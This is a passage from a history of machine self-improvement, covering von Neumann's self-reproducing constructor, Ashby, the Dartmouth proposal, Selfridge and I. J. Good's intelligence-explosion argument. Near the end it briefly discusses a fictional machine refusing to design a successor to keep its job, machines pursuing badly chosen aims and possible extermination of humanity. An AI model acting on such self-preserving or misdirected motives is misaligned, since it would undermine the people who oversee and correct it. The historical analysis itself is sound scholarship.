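The constructor is modelled on Turing's universal machine, which also works from a description. To make the machine reproduce, von Neumann gave it a tape that describes A, B and C. In the 1948 version, C first starts A, which reads the tape and builds a new A, B and C. C then starts B, which copies the tape and inserts the copy into the new machine. C then releases the new machine, which can repeat the process. In the Illinois version, A uses up the tape as it reads, so B must make three copies at the start to leave one each for parent and offspring.

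This arrangement avoids an infinite regress. A complete machine includes its tape, so a complete description would seem to need a description of the tape, which would contain a description of the tape, and so on. Von Neumann's tape describes only A, B and C. *From Idea to Reality*, a later chapter of the same history, identifies the essential step as using the tape in two ways, with the constructor following it as instructions and the copier duplicating it without interpreting it. The offspring gets its tape from the copier, so the tape doesn't need to describe itself.

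In a manuscript written in 1952 and 1953, von Neumann moved the design to a grid of square cells. A machine that fits in a 10-by-10 square has at most 100 cells, but its description takes up at least 212, so the machine can't contain its own description in this form. Copying the description avoids this problem because a copier of fixed size can duplicate a tape of any length.

The copier works from a description on a tape because the tape does not change while the copier reads it. To copy the parent directly, the copier would have to stimulate each part and watch how it reacted. In a working machine, stimulating one part could set off others and change the original during the inspection.

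### The complexity threshold

The same machine can also make something besides itself. If the tape describes A, B, C and some further device D, the offspring has a D as well. If one element of the tape changes by accident in the description of A, B or C, the offspring will probably be sterile. If the change is in the description of D, the offspring has a different device but can still reproduce, and its descendants inherit the difference. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, a set of university lecture notes, presents this capacity for evolution, rather than copying alone, as von Neumann's goal.

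In the Illinois lectures, von Neumann concluded that machines below a critical level of complexity can build only machines simpler than themselves, while more complex ones can build machines of equal or greater complexity, in a process that, "if properly arranged, can become explosive". He thought this level was in the millions of parts but had no good estimate. The grid version would have needed about 200,000 cells for one machine and its tape, too many for any computer of the time to simulate. According to *From Idea to Reality*, nobody ran even a simplified version until the 1990s.

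The construction shows that it is logically possible for a machine to make another as complicated as itself, or even something more complicated if it receives the description. But von Neumann acknowledged that this description is as complicated as the product, so somebody or something has to supply the extra complexity. He also said the claim about a threshold would stay vague until someone defined "complication", by which he meant how difficult and involved a machine's operations are.

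Luke Muehlhauser, writing as lukeprog (2012) in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, thought the Illinois passage came very close to stating the idea of an intelligence explosion. The word "explosive" does suggest one, but the machinery von Neumann described doesn't produce it, because its designs change by accident. If one copy in 10,000 has a useful change in device D, the improved machine's copies will still have useful changes at about the same rate, because a better D doesn't make accidental changes more likely to be useful. The number of machines can grow explosively, since each can make several more, but nothing in the design makes improvements come faster.

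Von Neumann knew he had not explained how machines could improve. The last of the main questions listed in his manuscript is whether machines that build machines could progress from less efficient types to more efficient ones. He left this open because he had no clear definition of "efficiency". He suggested that a machine could contain devices that altered its own tape in response to what had happened to it, so that its offspring would inherit the results of its experience. He called this a step in the right direction but thought it needed much more work.

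### McCulloch's constructor that learns

Warren McCulloch, an American neurophysiologist, attended von Neumann's 1948 lecture in Pasadena. In 1952 he described von Neumann's proposal and added that the constructor could learn, because it contained a universal computing machine. It could therefore "make other machines better adapted to its environment", or machines that changed as the environment changed.

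McCulloch was also working on how a machine might learn. In a paper he read that September and published in 1956 as *Toward some circuitry of ethical robots*, he argued that a circuit could work out the rules and winning moves of a game like chess just by playing against opponents who would stop whenever it made an illegal or losing move.

The economist Alfred Marshall had combined learning with reproduction much earlier, in "Ye Machine", a talk he gave at Cambridge in about 1867 that was not published until 1994. As *Babbage Meets Darwin* recounts, he imagined a machine in which a band connects any two wheels that turn together and tightens each time they do so again. He added that the machine might make others like itself, with small accidental differences, and that those best suited to their surroundings would last longest. In Marshall's scheme natural selection improves the design, whereas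 McCulloch suggested that a parent machine could use what it had learnt to make better offspring.

McCulloch's suggestion is the first in this history to give a reason, outside fiction, why a machine might *aim* at a better successor. But it doesn't explain how the machine would work out which changes to make to its design. Suppose a constructor discovers that girders usually drift in from the left, and learns to reach left first. It could write this habit onto the tape, and its offspring would start with it. A second arm on the left might help much more, but to add one, the machine would have to know more than how girders move. It would also have to know which changes to the tape would produce an arm, and whether the arm would get in the way of the other parts.

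### Ashby's chess player and intelligence amplifier

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby argued in a 1952 paper, "Can a Mechanical Chess-player Outplay its Designer?", that a machine could play chess better than the person who designed it. It can't do so if the designer specifies every good move, as Principia Cybernetica Web's *Intelligence Amplification* explains. Ashby instead proposed a machine that takes variations in its play from a random source, tries them in games and keeps those that lead to wins. Its designer has to know the rules and what counts as winning, but not how to win. Ashby had natural selection in mind, and his notebooks from this period describe both evolution and the chess machine as information amplifiers.

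Ashby generalised the argument in "Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier", a chapter in the 1956 collection *Automata Studies*. TIME's *Intelligence Amplifier* compared the proposed machine to a bulldozer, whose engine amplifies the driver's muscle power. Ashby equated intelligence with the power to select appropriately. His amplifier has one system that generates possible answers and another that selects among them. He defended using chance to generate the answers with the familiar observation that "any random sequence, if long enough, will contain all the answers".

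Selection can produce an answer the designer didn't know, as long as the designer can supply a test for it. For example, someone who can multiply but doesn't know how to factor 8,051 can build a machine that tries pairs of whole numbers greater than 1 and stops when their product is 8,051. It will stop at 83 and 97.

How long the search takes depends on how much the test reveals. If the answer is a particular string of 100 binary digits and the test shows only whether the whole string is right, random guessing would take about 10³⁰ tries on average, or some 40 trillion years at a billion tries a second. If the test could instead check ten digits at a time, each group would take about 1,000 tries and the whole answer about 10,000. The random source is the same in both cases, so much of the credit for the faster search belongs to whoever devised a test that recognises partial answers.

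Chess results give very little information about whether one strategy is better than another. Ignoring draws, a player no better than its opponent wins about 200 games in 400, give or take 10 by luck. A new strategy that wins 55 per cent of the time would win about 220, just enough to distinguish it from an equal player. If one random change in 100 produces such a strategy, finding it takes about 40,000 games at 400 games per change, and a couple of worthless changes will probably also reach 220 wins by luck. Quick rules for rejecting moves would shorten the search, but Ashby noted that eliminating wrong moves may eliminate too much. A rule against losing the queen, for instance, would also reject a queen sacrifice that wins the game.

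Someone could also use an amplifier to look for better amplifiers, but the number of games needed would multiply. If an amplifier needs 40,000 games to find one improvement in play, testing one new amplifier would take about 40,000 games, and testing 100 would take about four million.

### Trial and error, or reasoning about designs

The four questions from the post office example bring out how these schemes differ.

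| Scheme | What is changed? | Who makes the change? | Who judges the result? | Does the improved machine make the next improvement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butler's machines, 1863 and 1872 | The design of each generation | People, using existing machines | People, by what serves their interests | Only as a tool that people use |
| Campbell's story, 1932 | The whole machine | F-1 and then F-2, with ideas from Roal | The machines, mainly by whether they can stop the invaders | Yes: F-1 makes F-2, which makes the being of force |
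| Von Neumann's constructor, 1948 and 1949 | The tape | Accident | Nobody; survival, if machines compete for space | No: it passes on changes but does not seek them |
| McCulloch's constructor, 1952 | The design of the offspring | The parent, using what it has learnt | The environment | Possibly, if the offspring also learn |
| Ashby's chess player, 1952 | The way the machine plays | A random source | The results of games, under a rule the designer chose | No: better play does not improve the search |
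| Ashby's amplifier, 1956 | The proposed answer | A random generator | A selector that applies the designer's test | No, unless someone sets it to design amplifiers |

Von Neumann's and Ashby's machines can discover that a design is better only by trying it. An engineer can often calculate the load on a bridge instead, which can rule out a hundred designs before any is built and show which beam to thicken. Turing wrote in 1950 about machines predicting the effects of changes, but he did not connect this to a machine that builds other machines. A constructor that could make such predictions could work out a better tape instead of waiting for a lucky accident, and could give its successor a better method of working out tapes.

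## "Self-improvement" in the Dartmouth proposal of 1955

John McCarthy, a young mathematician at Dartmouth College, and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, edited the collection in which Ashby's amplifier appeared. McCarthy found many of the submissions pedestrian, and Shannon had wanted a modest title that did not mention machine intelligence. In *The Dartmouth Conference*, McCarthy (1987) recalled that he therefore chose a bolder name, artificial intelligence, when he planned a summer meeting on the subject. Marvin Minsky, who had built a machine that simulated learning in nerve nets, and Nathaniel Rochester of IBM joined them in requesting funding.

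In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund ten men for two months of work. The project was based on their conjecture that people could in principle describe every aspect of learning, and every other feature of intelligence, precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They planned to look for ways to make machines use language, form abstractions and concepts, solve problems that only people could then solve, "and improve themselves". They thought a well-chosen group could make a significant advance "in one or more of these problems" in a single summer. This prediction had a deadline, but a significant advance on language alone would have fulfilled it, so it did not commit them to any progress on self-improvement.

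### Item 5 and its neighbour

The proposal then lists seven aspects of the problem. Item 5, "Self-Improvement", is three sentences and 41 words long. The proposal predicts that a truly intelligent machine will probably "carry out activities which may best be described as self-improvement". It adds that some schemes for this exist and deserve further study, and that the question can probably be studied abstractly as well.

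According to the first sentence, if somebody builds a truly intelligent machine, it will probably improve itself. Turing's child machine would instead start with very little intelligence and acquire the rest by learning. The two ideas are compatible, since a child becomes clever by learning and goes on learning as a clever adult. But the proposal does not explain whether improvement would produce the intelligence or follow from it.

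The Dartmouth proposal also left open all four questions from the post office example, so any of the three versions of the letter sorter would fit it. The thing that changes could be a set of weights, a learning rule or a whole program. The word "self" rules out an engineer who redesigns the machine for each gain, but it allows a fixed rule that an engineer wrote once. The proposal gave no measure of "better", so a machine that plays better chess and a machine that learns chess faster would both qualify. It did not discuss whether an improved machine would make the next improvement, and it set no date.

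Lack of space can't be the whole explanation, because item 4, "Theory of the Size of a Calculation", is only one sentence longer than the item on self-improvement and far more definite. It starts from the idea that a problem is well defined if a machine can test whether a proposed answer is valid. A combination lock is an example, because it either opens or stays shut. One way to solve such a problem is to try every answer in order, which takes up to 10,000 tries for a four-digit lock and up to a million for a six-digit one. The proposal calls this method inefficient and says that excluding it requires a criterion for the efficiency of a calculation. That criterion requires a way to measure the complexity of calculating devices, which in turn requires a theory of the complexity of functions. The item ends by crediting Shannon and McCarthy with partial results.

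A mathematician could have started work on item 4 immediately, but item 5 gave no mechanical test for whether one machine is better than another. Without one, self-improvement was not yet a well-defined problem by the proposal's own definition. Even with such a test, it would have met the difficulty described in item 4, because trying every possible program in order is hopeless, as Turing had noted in 1948.

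Item 1 suggests why a machine that improved its own programs would have been welcome. The proposal describes the main obstacle as "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have", and treats the speed and memory of computers as less important. Turing had faced the same shortage of programs in 1950, and had proposed replacing most of the programming with teaching. The Dartmouth proposal does not connect the shortage with item 5.

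### What the four authors planned to work on

Each author added a statement of his own research plans. These statements are the best evidence of what the four had in mind, but McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (2006), a magazine reprint under the same title, omits them. None of the four uses the term "self-improvement" in his statement, so any connection with item 5 is an inference.

Minsky began with a machine that a trainer teaches by trial and error, using a criterion of success or failure. He thought it would not be difficult to design, but would progress through a complicated environment "only through painfully slow steps" unless it could form abstractions of what it sensed and matching abstractions of what it did. By pairing the two, it could predict how an action would change what it sensed, and gradually build an internal model of its environment. Given a problem, it would look for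 solutions inside the model before acting. To knock a ball off a shelf, for example, it could reject most swings of its arm before moving, instead of swinging until the ball happened to fall. Minsky expected this behaviour to look "imaginative".

Minsky's machine would learn from experience, and its model of the environment would save it many failed attempts. The model did not cover the machine's own workings. If it had, the machine could also have used it to try out changes to itself, a possibility Turing had mentioned in 1950.

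Rochester wanted to know how a machine could be original. He borrowed the psychologist Kenneth Craik's idea that thinking consists of building little engines in the brain that simulate the world and predict what it will do. When every reasonable approach to a problem fails, the engine is predicting wrongly, and the thinker has to try modifications until one works. Rochester compared such a thinker to a computer whose stored rules for the problem are "slightly wrong".

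Rochester thought that randomness would help to find the right modification, partly because it might overcome the programmer's shortsightedness and prejudices, but that it needed guidance. If a computer ran a random number as an instruction once in every 10,000 steps, the result would probably be chaos, and then the computer would stop. He noticed that a tired or slightly drunk person makes mistakes that almost make sense, whereas an error in a computer is as likely to turn 1,204 into 9,204 as into 1,205. He wondered whether small errors in the brain supply useful randomness.

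Of the four, Rochester came closest to describing a machine that rewrites its own program, but he wanted the rewriting to solve a hard problem. The machine's way of finding modifications stays the same from one problem to the next, so this too is learning from experience.

McCarthy planned to study language. He doubted that trial and error applied directly to sensing and moving would ever produce complicated behaviour, and wanted machines to form conjectures and test them instead. For this he hoped to construct an artificial language with some of the strengths of English, including its speakers' ability to refer to themselves and comment on their progress with a problem. A machine with such a language could record that it had tried one method six times without success, and reason about what to try next. That comes close to learning to learn, because the machine can examine its own way of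 working. McCarthy's stated hope was more modest, that people could use the language to program a machine "to learn to play games well and do other tasks".

One of Shannon's two topics was how to compute reliably with unreliable parts. The other was a series of theoretical environments, starting with very simple ones, and a matching series of "brain models" that would adapt to them. Each model would learn within its own environment, but Shannon would work out the next model himself. Turing had divided the work in the same way between child machines, which learn, and the experimenter who builds them.

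### Which schemes?

Item 3, on networks of artificial neurons, names nine researchers, and item 4 names two. Item 5 names nobody, so "some schemes" could refer to several things the authors might have known by August 1955.

Ashby's work is a strong candidate for what the proposal refers to, since Shannon and McCarthy were already editing the collection that would include his chapter, though they may not have had the chapter yet. Minsky had a scheme of his own in his doctoral thesis. Turing's child machine had been in print for five years, and McCarthy later named von Neumann among the scientists he knew to be interested in intelligent machines. If the proposal refers to Ashby's or Minsky's work, self-improvement would mean learning by trial and error, while a reference to von Neumann's constructor would also bring in machines that build other machines. The record does not settle which of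 these the four authors meant, or whether they all meant the same ones.

### The summer of 1956

The foundation gave about half the money. In May 1956 McCarthy told the foundation that the group would concentrate on programming a computer to form concepts and generalisations, and he did not mention self-improvement. Grace Solomonoff's *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956* reconstructs the meeting from attendees' notes. The meeting lasted about eight weeks, from around 18 June to 17 August. Only McCarthy, Minsky and Ray Solomonoff, a researcher from New York, stayed for all of it, and between three and eight people came to a typical session.

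On 7 August McCarthy asked the others whether they would work together on chess. Minsky strongly opposed it and others agreed without enthusiasm, so nothing came of the idea. McCarthy remembered no real joint work and no report on the summer. By his account, only Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, whose Logic Theorist proved theorems, and Samuel, whose program played checkers, had results from working programs. The participants did not agree on a general theory of learning or on what it would mean for a machine to improve itself.

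Several of them nevertheless worked on parts of the question. Ray Solomonoff wrote and circulated a paper called "An Inductive Inference Machine", which he discussed at length with Minsky. It described how machines could improve themselves using symbolic prediction methods, each with a value for how well it had predicted so far. Simon remembered it as a proposal for a system that would learn from worked examples. Suppose, for example, that the machine has seen that 3 + 4 gives 7 and that 5 + 1 gives 6. A method that repeats the larger number predicts 4 and 5, so its value falls, while a method that counts on from the first number is right both times, so its value rises. The machine's methods and their values change, but the way it assigns those values does not. When Solomonoff presented the idea on 10 July, Shannon suggested simulating it by hand, and McCarthy worried about how long some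 of the searches would take.

Solomonoff's notes also show that participants discussed machines acquiring rules for "program improvement". McCarthy was considering a machine that worked within one particular system of formal logic. Solomonoff objected that everything the machine learned would be about that system, and that its rules for improving programs would probably be useless for a problem in trigonometry. This is a serious difficulty for learning to learn, because a machine can get better at improving itself on one kind of problem and still have to start again on the next.

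Ashby described a machine with a worse version of the same problem. His homeostat had four electrical units, each with a magnetic needle. Whenever a needle swung too far, the machine switched some of its connections, and it kept switching them until all the needles settled. It could adapt to a new situation this way, but it kept no memory of earlier solutions. Once it had adapted to a second situation, readapting to the first took as long as it had originally. The time it needed to adapt also grew exponentially with the number of units.

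On 13 August Minsky described a machine that would prove geometry theorems by drawing diagrams. He wanted to use it to study heuristics, rules of thumb that guide a search without guaranteeing success. According to Solomonoff's notes, he hoped eventually to generalise about them, "so that one can get methods of inventing new ones". It is unclear from the notes whether the machine would do the inventing, which would be learning to learn, or Minsky and his colleagues would, which would be ordinary research.

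### Selfridge's "seeds of self-improvement"

Oliver Selfridge, who had attended the meeting, used the word "self-improvement" for something much more definite two years later, when he presented his Pandemonium model at a 1958 symposium in Teddington, England. By then Richard Friedberg's machine for evolving programs and Samuel's player were also running. In *Pandemonium*, Selfridge (1959) wrote of "the seeds of self-improvement" in a machine that learns to recognise patterns nobody has fully specified, such as the dots and dashes of hand-keyed Morse code.

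The machine consists of layers of simple units, which Selfridge called demons. Each unit in the lower layer is a detector that measures one feature of the signal. The layer above has one unit for each pattern, which multiplies each detector's output by a weight and adds up the results. A unit at the top picks the pattern with the highest total. The detectors work side by side and largely independently. One reason Selfridge gave for this design is that such an assembly is easier to modify than a machine in which every part affects every other.

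The improvement takes place in a loop.

1. A person presents signals and tells the machine which pattern each one was, so that the machine has a score.
2. The machine makes small changes to the weights and keeps those that raise the score, until it finds few that help.
3. It works out how much each detector matters, by adding up the sizes of the weights that the pattern units give it, and removes the detectors with the lowest totals.
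4. It makes new detectors, either by randomly altering a detector that has survived or by combining the outputs of two.
5. It returns to the second step and adjusts the weights again.

In an invented example of this loop, three detectors each give 1 for yes and 0 for no. The first checks whether a signal is longer than the one before, the second whether it lasts more than a fifth of a second, and the third whether a long pause follows. A fast sender keys a dash, and the detectors give 1, 0 and 1. The dash unit has weights of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, for a total of 0.5. The dot unit has weights of −0.1, −0.2 and 0.7, for a total of 0.6, so the machine wrongly chooses the dot. It then raises the dash unit's first weight to 0.6, which brings the dash total to 0.7 and corrects the choice. It keeps the change only if the score over many signals also rises, for example from 80 in 100 to 83.

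After many such changes, the weights for the pause detector have shrunk to 0.05 and −0.05. Their sizes add up to 0.1, while the total for each of the other detectors is above 1. The machine therefore replaces the pause detector with an altered copy of the first detector. The new detector checks whether a signal is at least *twice* as long as the one before.

Replacing detectors does more than adjusting weights because it changes which features the machine can detect. The letter sorter was stuck at 90 per cent because no set of weights on its existing features could do better, and a new feature might have got it past that limit. But a person wrote Pandemonium's rules for scoring, removing and creating detectors, and the machine never changes them. It can therefore get better at Morse code but not at making detectors. Like the sorter, it learns from experience, though in a more powerful way.

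Selfridge also suggested applying the same selection to a crowd of Pandemoniums, eliminating the poor ones and letting the rest generate new machines like themselves. These successors would arise through variation and selection, much like the descendants of von Neumann's constructor, without any machine working out a better design.

Selfridge kept this practical idea of improvement all his life. In *An Interview with Oliver Selfridge*, which Husbands conducted in 2006, Selfridge contrasted improving with optimising, because "the best" assumes that the world stays still. He wanted software that noticed what it did and did it better the second time, and complained that it was hard to think of a computer task where this happened.

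### Where learning fits among the seven items

The Dartmouth proposal puts learning at the centre of its opening conjecture, yet none of its seven items has learning as its heading. The items on neuron nets and abstraction are about forming concepts, and the one on randomness is about creativity. A machine that gets better at a task through practice fits most naturally under item 5, "Self-improvement". Minsky's trainable machine, Shannon's adapting models and McCarthy's game player are all examples. The proposal therefore supports reading "self-improvement" as learning from experience.

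Item 5 may refer to something more ambitious than ordinary learning, perhaps learning to learn, since it associates self-improvement with a "truly intelligent" machine and Minsky thought a simple trainable one was not difficult to design. McCarthy's language, in which a machine could discuss its own progress, would have been useful for learning to learn. But neither he nor the others proposed that the machine should revise its learning rule, so this reading is possible but has little support in the text. A machine that designs its successor fits item 5 only because the wording is so broad. In 1955 none of the four described a machine that designs another machine, or suggested that one improvement would make the next one easier.

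## Good's 1959 lecture and the machine put to work designing machines

On 17 December 1958, a little over three years after the Dartmouth proposal, I. J. Good lectured at an IBM laboratory in Yorktown Heights, New York. IBM printed the text the following June as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). In it, Good defined learning and learning to learn, and near the end he predicted what would happen once people used a machine to design a better one.

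Good was a Cambridge mathematician and a strong chess player who joined the British codebreakers at Bletchley Park in May 1941. He worked there as a statistician under Turing, and *The Secret Life of I. J. Good* (Zabell, 2023) traces his approach to statistics to that work. Good recalled in an interview, *A Conversation with I. J. Good* (Banks, 1996), that he and Turing also discussed machine intelligence and automatic chess. He spent most of the 1950s in secret government work. IBM then hired him as a consultant for a few weeks, partly to evaluate a new kind of machine called the perceptron, which he discusses in much of his 1959 lecture.

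### What the perceptron could learn

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, wanted a machine that would learn to tell shapes apart without anyone programming a description of them. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the *New York Times* announced the machine in July 1958 as an "Electronic 'Brain'" that taught itself.

*The Perceptron* (Rosenblatt, 1958) described a network of sensory points that respond to light, association units that take signals from randomly chosen points, and response units that give the answer. In the version Good explained, an association unit counts the active points that excite it, subtracts the number of active points that inhibit it, and multiplies the result by a number called its value. In an invented example, a square activates five exciting points and two inhibiting points of a unit with a value of 1, so the unit sends 3 to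 the response "square". Another unit sends 4 to the response "circle", so the machine wrongly answers "circle". The experimenter then reinforces the units that send signals to "square". If this raises the first unit's value to 1.5, that unit will send 4.5 the next time, and the machine will answer correctly.

Like the letter sorter, the perceptron learns from experience. Its values change, but the rule for reinforcing them stays fixed, and the experimenter judges the answers. Good was not very impressed by the results so far. Rosenblatt seemed to have withdrawn all his theorems about the machine, and Good had heard only a rumour that it could tell squares from circles. Good thought it might do this if it had already seen so many shapes that any new square covered nearly the same area as an old one. He credited Rosenblatt with choosing a good name, with publicity that had helped bring in a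 $100,000 grant, and with raising problems that deserved mathematicians' attention.

### Learning of type II

Good defines learning for "an organization with an aim" that has a procedure for trying to achieve it. The organisation learns if it modifies the procedure in the light of experience in a way that tends to improve it. Since the changes only have to tend towards improvement, a machine can be learning even if some of them make things worse. The letter sorter might adjust its weights after one oddly addressed letter, missort the next two, and still improve over a thousand letters. An "organization" can also be an animal or a team of engineers.

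Good then pointed out that the method of modifying a procedure is itself a procedure, which he called a type II procedure. Type II learning modifies that method in light of experience, again with some tendency to improve it. He added "and so on", which implies a type III and further types above it. In the post office example, the levels are as follows:

| | What the machine modifies | In the post office |
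|---|---|---|
| Learning | The procedure for its task | The weights that decide the tray |
| Learning of type II | The procedure for modifying that procedure | The rule that changes a weight by 0.1 after an error |
| Learning of type III | The procedure for modifying the type II procedure | The way of comparing one correction rule with another |

Turing had imagined in 1951 that his machine with indexes might replace its own rule for choosing what to do, but Good's definition applies to any machine that learns. Good was used to such hierarchies from statistics, and told Banks that in 1952 he had written about a hierarchy of probabilities. For example, a statistician who doesn't know how often a coin will land heads can assign a probability to each possible frequency, and still be unsure about those probabilities.

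A real machine can't have endless levels, so the top one stays fixed unless some procedure can modify itself. Good conjectured that the brain arranges its levels in space, with successive layers of the cortex corresponding "to some extent" to higher types of learning. He combined this with a suggestion by the British zoologist J. Z. Young that young brains contain more randomness, which learning gradually uses up. Good supposed that the randomness is used up first in the outer layers, then further inwards as the brain forms higher abstractions. He cited no experiment for this and didn't explain how one layer would change the way another learns, so engineers had no mechanism for type II learning to copy.

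### A machine that rewards itself

Rosenblatt's perceptron needed an experimenter to reinforce its correct answers, but Good considered how a machine might improve without one. People learn from their own thinking as well as from outside events, and a child takes pleasure in understanding things. Good remembered feeling this pleasure at the age of three. For a machine, he defined understanding as an adequate way of symbolising, coding or classifying what it senses. If an automaton could detect that it had found a better classification, it could "reward" itself by reinforcing the procedures that had succeeded. It could then sometimes improve without producing any outward response for a teacher to mark.

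Good saw that the difficulty was how the machine would recognise an improvement. He knew of a solution for cases where the things to be classified are sets of measurements that fall into clusters, because statisticians could calculate how well a classification separates the clusters. Suppose a machine measures six leaves from two kinds of tree and gets lengths of 1, 2, 3, 11, 12 and 13 centimetres. It scores a classification by squaring each leaf's distance from the average of its group and adding up the squares. A lower total is better. The total is about 63 if the machine divides the leaves between 2 and 3, and 4 if it divides them between 3 and 11. The machine can therefore reward itself for moving the boundary, although nobody has told it which leaf came from which tree.

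However, a machine that can use as many groups as it likes can get a perfect total of zero by giving every leaf its own group, without learning anything about trees. The score therefore works only if something also penalises complicated classifications. Good thought that a machine dealing with more general classes would need a measure of how simple a description is. He wanted the simplicity and cogency of a hypothesis to determine its initial probability, which the machine could then update on the evidence using Bayes's theorem. Suppose the machine starts by treating a simple hypothesis as four times as probable as a complicated one. If it then observes something ten times as probable under the complicated hypothesis, the odds become 10 to 4 in favour of the complicated one.

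Nobody had an adequate measure of simplicity in 1958. Good thought that people rely on aesthetic pleasure instead, and that an automaton should likewise tend to reinforce circuits that correspond to simple hypotheses. He thought even a measure "nowhere near optimal" would be useful. He also suggested how a brain might favour simple ideas without measuring their simplicity. If an idea was simple enough to be present all at once, in circuits that stay active for about a quarter of a second, it would strengthen those circuits. A more complicated thought would leave a weaker trace.

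This mechanism would make simple ideas easier to remember whether or not they were true, so it doesn't solve the problem of recognising an improvement. An explicit measure would come closer, but its designer would still decide what counts as better, even though the machine gave itself the reward.

### From learning to designing

On the last page of the lecture, Good guessed that efficient intelligent machines would combine a general-purpose computer with partly random networks. The computer would handle the parts of thinking that people had fully analysed. He wrote that once people had designed a good enough machine, "say at a cost of $100,000,000", they could put it to work designing an even better one. "At this point an 'explosion' will clearly occur." He predicted that machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and that people would no longer need to work.

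Good did not mention type II learning here, or say that the designing machine would learn at all. By his definition, a machine whose aim is to design machines learns when its way of designing tends to improve, and type II learning could make that improvement faster. But his prediction doesn't depend on learning, because a fixed routine can also design a better machine, as in the post office example.

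One of the reasons for optimism Good gave a page earlier would have supported the argument better. He called natural evolution "extremely wasteful and blind" and contrasted it with artificial selection, which people can control intelligently. If intelligence lets people design faster than evolution does, a more intelligent machine should be able to design faster than people, though Good did not draw this conclusion.

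Good also did not say that the process would repeat. The word "explosion" makes sense only if the better machine goes on to design the next, since a single better machine is just one improvement. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) notes that this repetition is only implicit in Good's 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, and it is only implicit in the lecture too. Good did not explain in the lecture what "good enough" meant, but in the 1965 paper he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one able to far surpass any person in all intellectual activities.

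Good's 1959 lecture goes further than the earlier proposals for machines that build machines. Von Neumann's constructor relied on accidents for a new design, and McCulloch didn't explain how his machine would turn what it had learnt into one. Good expected his machine to do the work of an engineer, and to do it better than people could.

Good thought the result might be a Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. He wrote that the important thing would be "to give them the aim of serving human beings". By his definition, learning improves a machine's procedure for achieving its aim but does not correct the aim, so a machine with a badly chosen aim would pursue it more effectively as it learnt. He did not discuss whether a machine designing its successor would give it the same aim.

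### Why the transition might be short

Good believed that a mechanical brain would probably not be of much use until it was "somewhere near to the critical size". He didn't define critical size, a term Turing had applied to minds when he compared them with atomic piles. In context, it seems to mean the size at which a machine becomes good enough to design a better one. If machines are almost useless below that size and produce an explosion above it, little time will pass between having no very good machine and having a great many exceedingly good ones.

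The length of this transition depends on the size at which artificial brains become useful. Suppose engineers double the size of the largest one every two years. People will have useful machines for about eight months before the explosion starts if brains become useful at 80 per cent of the critical size, but for more than thirteen years if they become useful at 1 per cent. Good gave no evidence that brains would become useful only near the critical size.

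Good concluded that work on simulating intelligence on ordinary computers was especially important because it would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. He didn't explain how. The most likely reason is that a program can do one useful thing, such as proving theorems, without being anything like a complete brain, so people would meet partly intelligent machines years earlier.

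The same work might also make the explosion happen sooner, though Good considered only the earlier start of the transition. He expected efficient intelligent machines to be part general-purpose computer, so progress on programs would help to build them too. If programs made machines useful ten years earlier and led to the critical machine twelve years earlier, the transition would be two years shorter.

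### Twenty years, multiplied or divided by 1½

Good made his forecast because he thought anyone deciding how much to spend on artificial brains had to guess the chances of success. He thought it more likely than not ("odds on") that people would develop "a really useful artificial brain" within the next 100 years. If they did, he guessed it would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or about 13 to 30 years.

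Dividing and multiplying 20 years by 1½ gives a range of about 13.3 to 30 years. Counted from the lecture, that runs from the spring of 1972 to the end of 1988. Counting from the printed text moves both ends about six months later, so the forecast covers roughly 1972 to 1989, with a central guess of about 1979. The range extends ten years after the central guess but less than seven years before it because Good expressed his uncertainty as a ratio.

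Good took the human cortex to have about five billion neurons, the accepted estimate at the time, and thought that a chimpanzee had almost as many, so an artificial brain might need an enormous number of parts. But he expected that within ten years electronic units might be a million times as fast as neurons, as well as more reliable, very small and inexpensive. At five billion units, his $100 million machine would have cost two cents a unit. He also noted that programs had already simulated intelligence with limited success.

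Good's guess applies only if a really useful artificial brain appears within the 100 years. If the first one appeared in 2000, the guess would be wrong, because that year is outside his range. If none appeared by the end of 2058, the guess would not apply, and only the opinion that success within a century was odds on would look mistaken. Good didn't say how confident he was in the range, or what a brain would have to do to be "really useful".

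Good's dates are for the useful brain, and he predicted the explosion without a date, on the condition that people first design a machine that is good enough. Muehlhauser (2016), in a study of past AI forecasts, says the lecture appears to predict an intelligence explosion within the next few decades. He quotes the 20-year guess and the explosion passage together, with an ellipsis between them. The critical-size argument, which he doesn't quote, gives this reading some support, since a really useful brain would already be close to the explosion, but Good called that premise only probable. In 1962, in another passage that Muehlhauser quotes, Good did date the explosion itself, guessing 1978.

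## Good's 1965 argument for an intelligence explosion

Good returned to the idea of an intelligence explosion in talks he gave in Los Angeles in October 1962 and at an engineers' meeting the following January, then turned the talks into his 1965 paper. Most of the paper presents a theory of how brains store memories and meanings. The argument for an explosion takes up one short paragraph and has four steps.

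1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of these activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

The first two steps imply that the machine is better than any person at designing machines. The third step needs slightly more reasoning, because "even better" has to mean better than the ultraintelligent machine itself. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010), a philosophical analysis of the argument, supplied that reasoning. The ultraintelligent machine is a better designer than any person, so it can design a better machine than people can. If people designed the ultraintelligent machine, it can therefore design a better machine than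 itself.

Good's argument overlooks the fact that many engineers work together to design large machines. His definition compares the machine with any single person, but a machine could outdo each engineer in a firm and still design worse machines than the whole firm does.

The third step also shows only that the machine *could* design a better one. Good mentioned a science fiction story in which a machine refuses because it doesn't want to lose its job. He replied that such a machine could still acquire new equipment and gradually improve itself "out of all recognition". His reply covers a machine that fears for its job, but not one that has no wish to improve. Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacle to an explosion is a lack of motivation or a contrary motivation. People might decide not to build such machines, or the machines might decide that creating successors was not in their interests.

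### The ratio between one gain and the next

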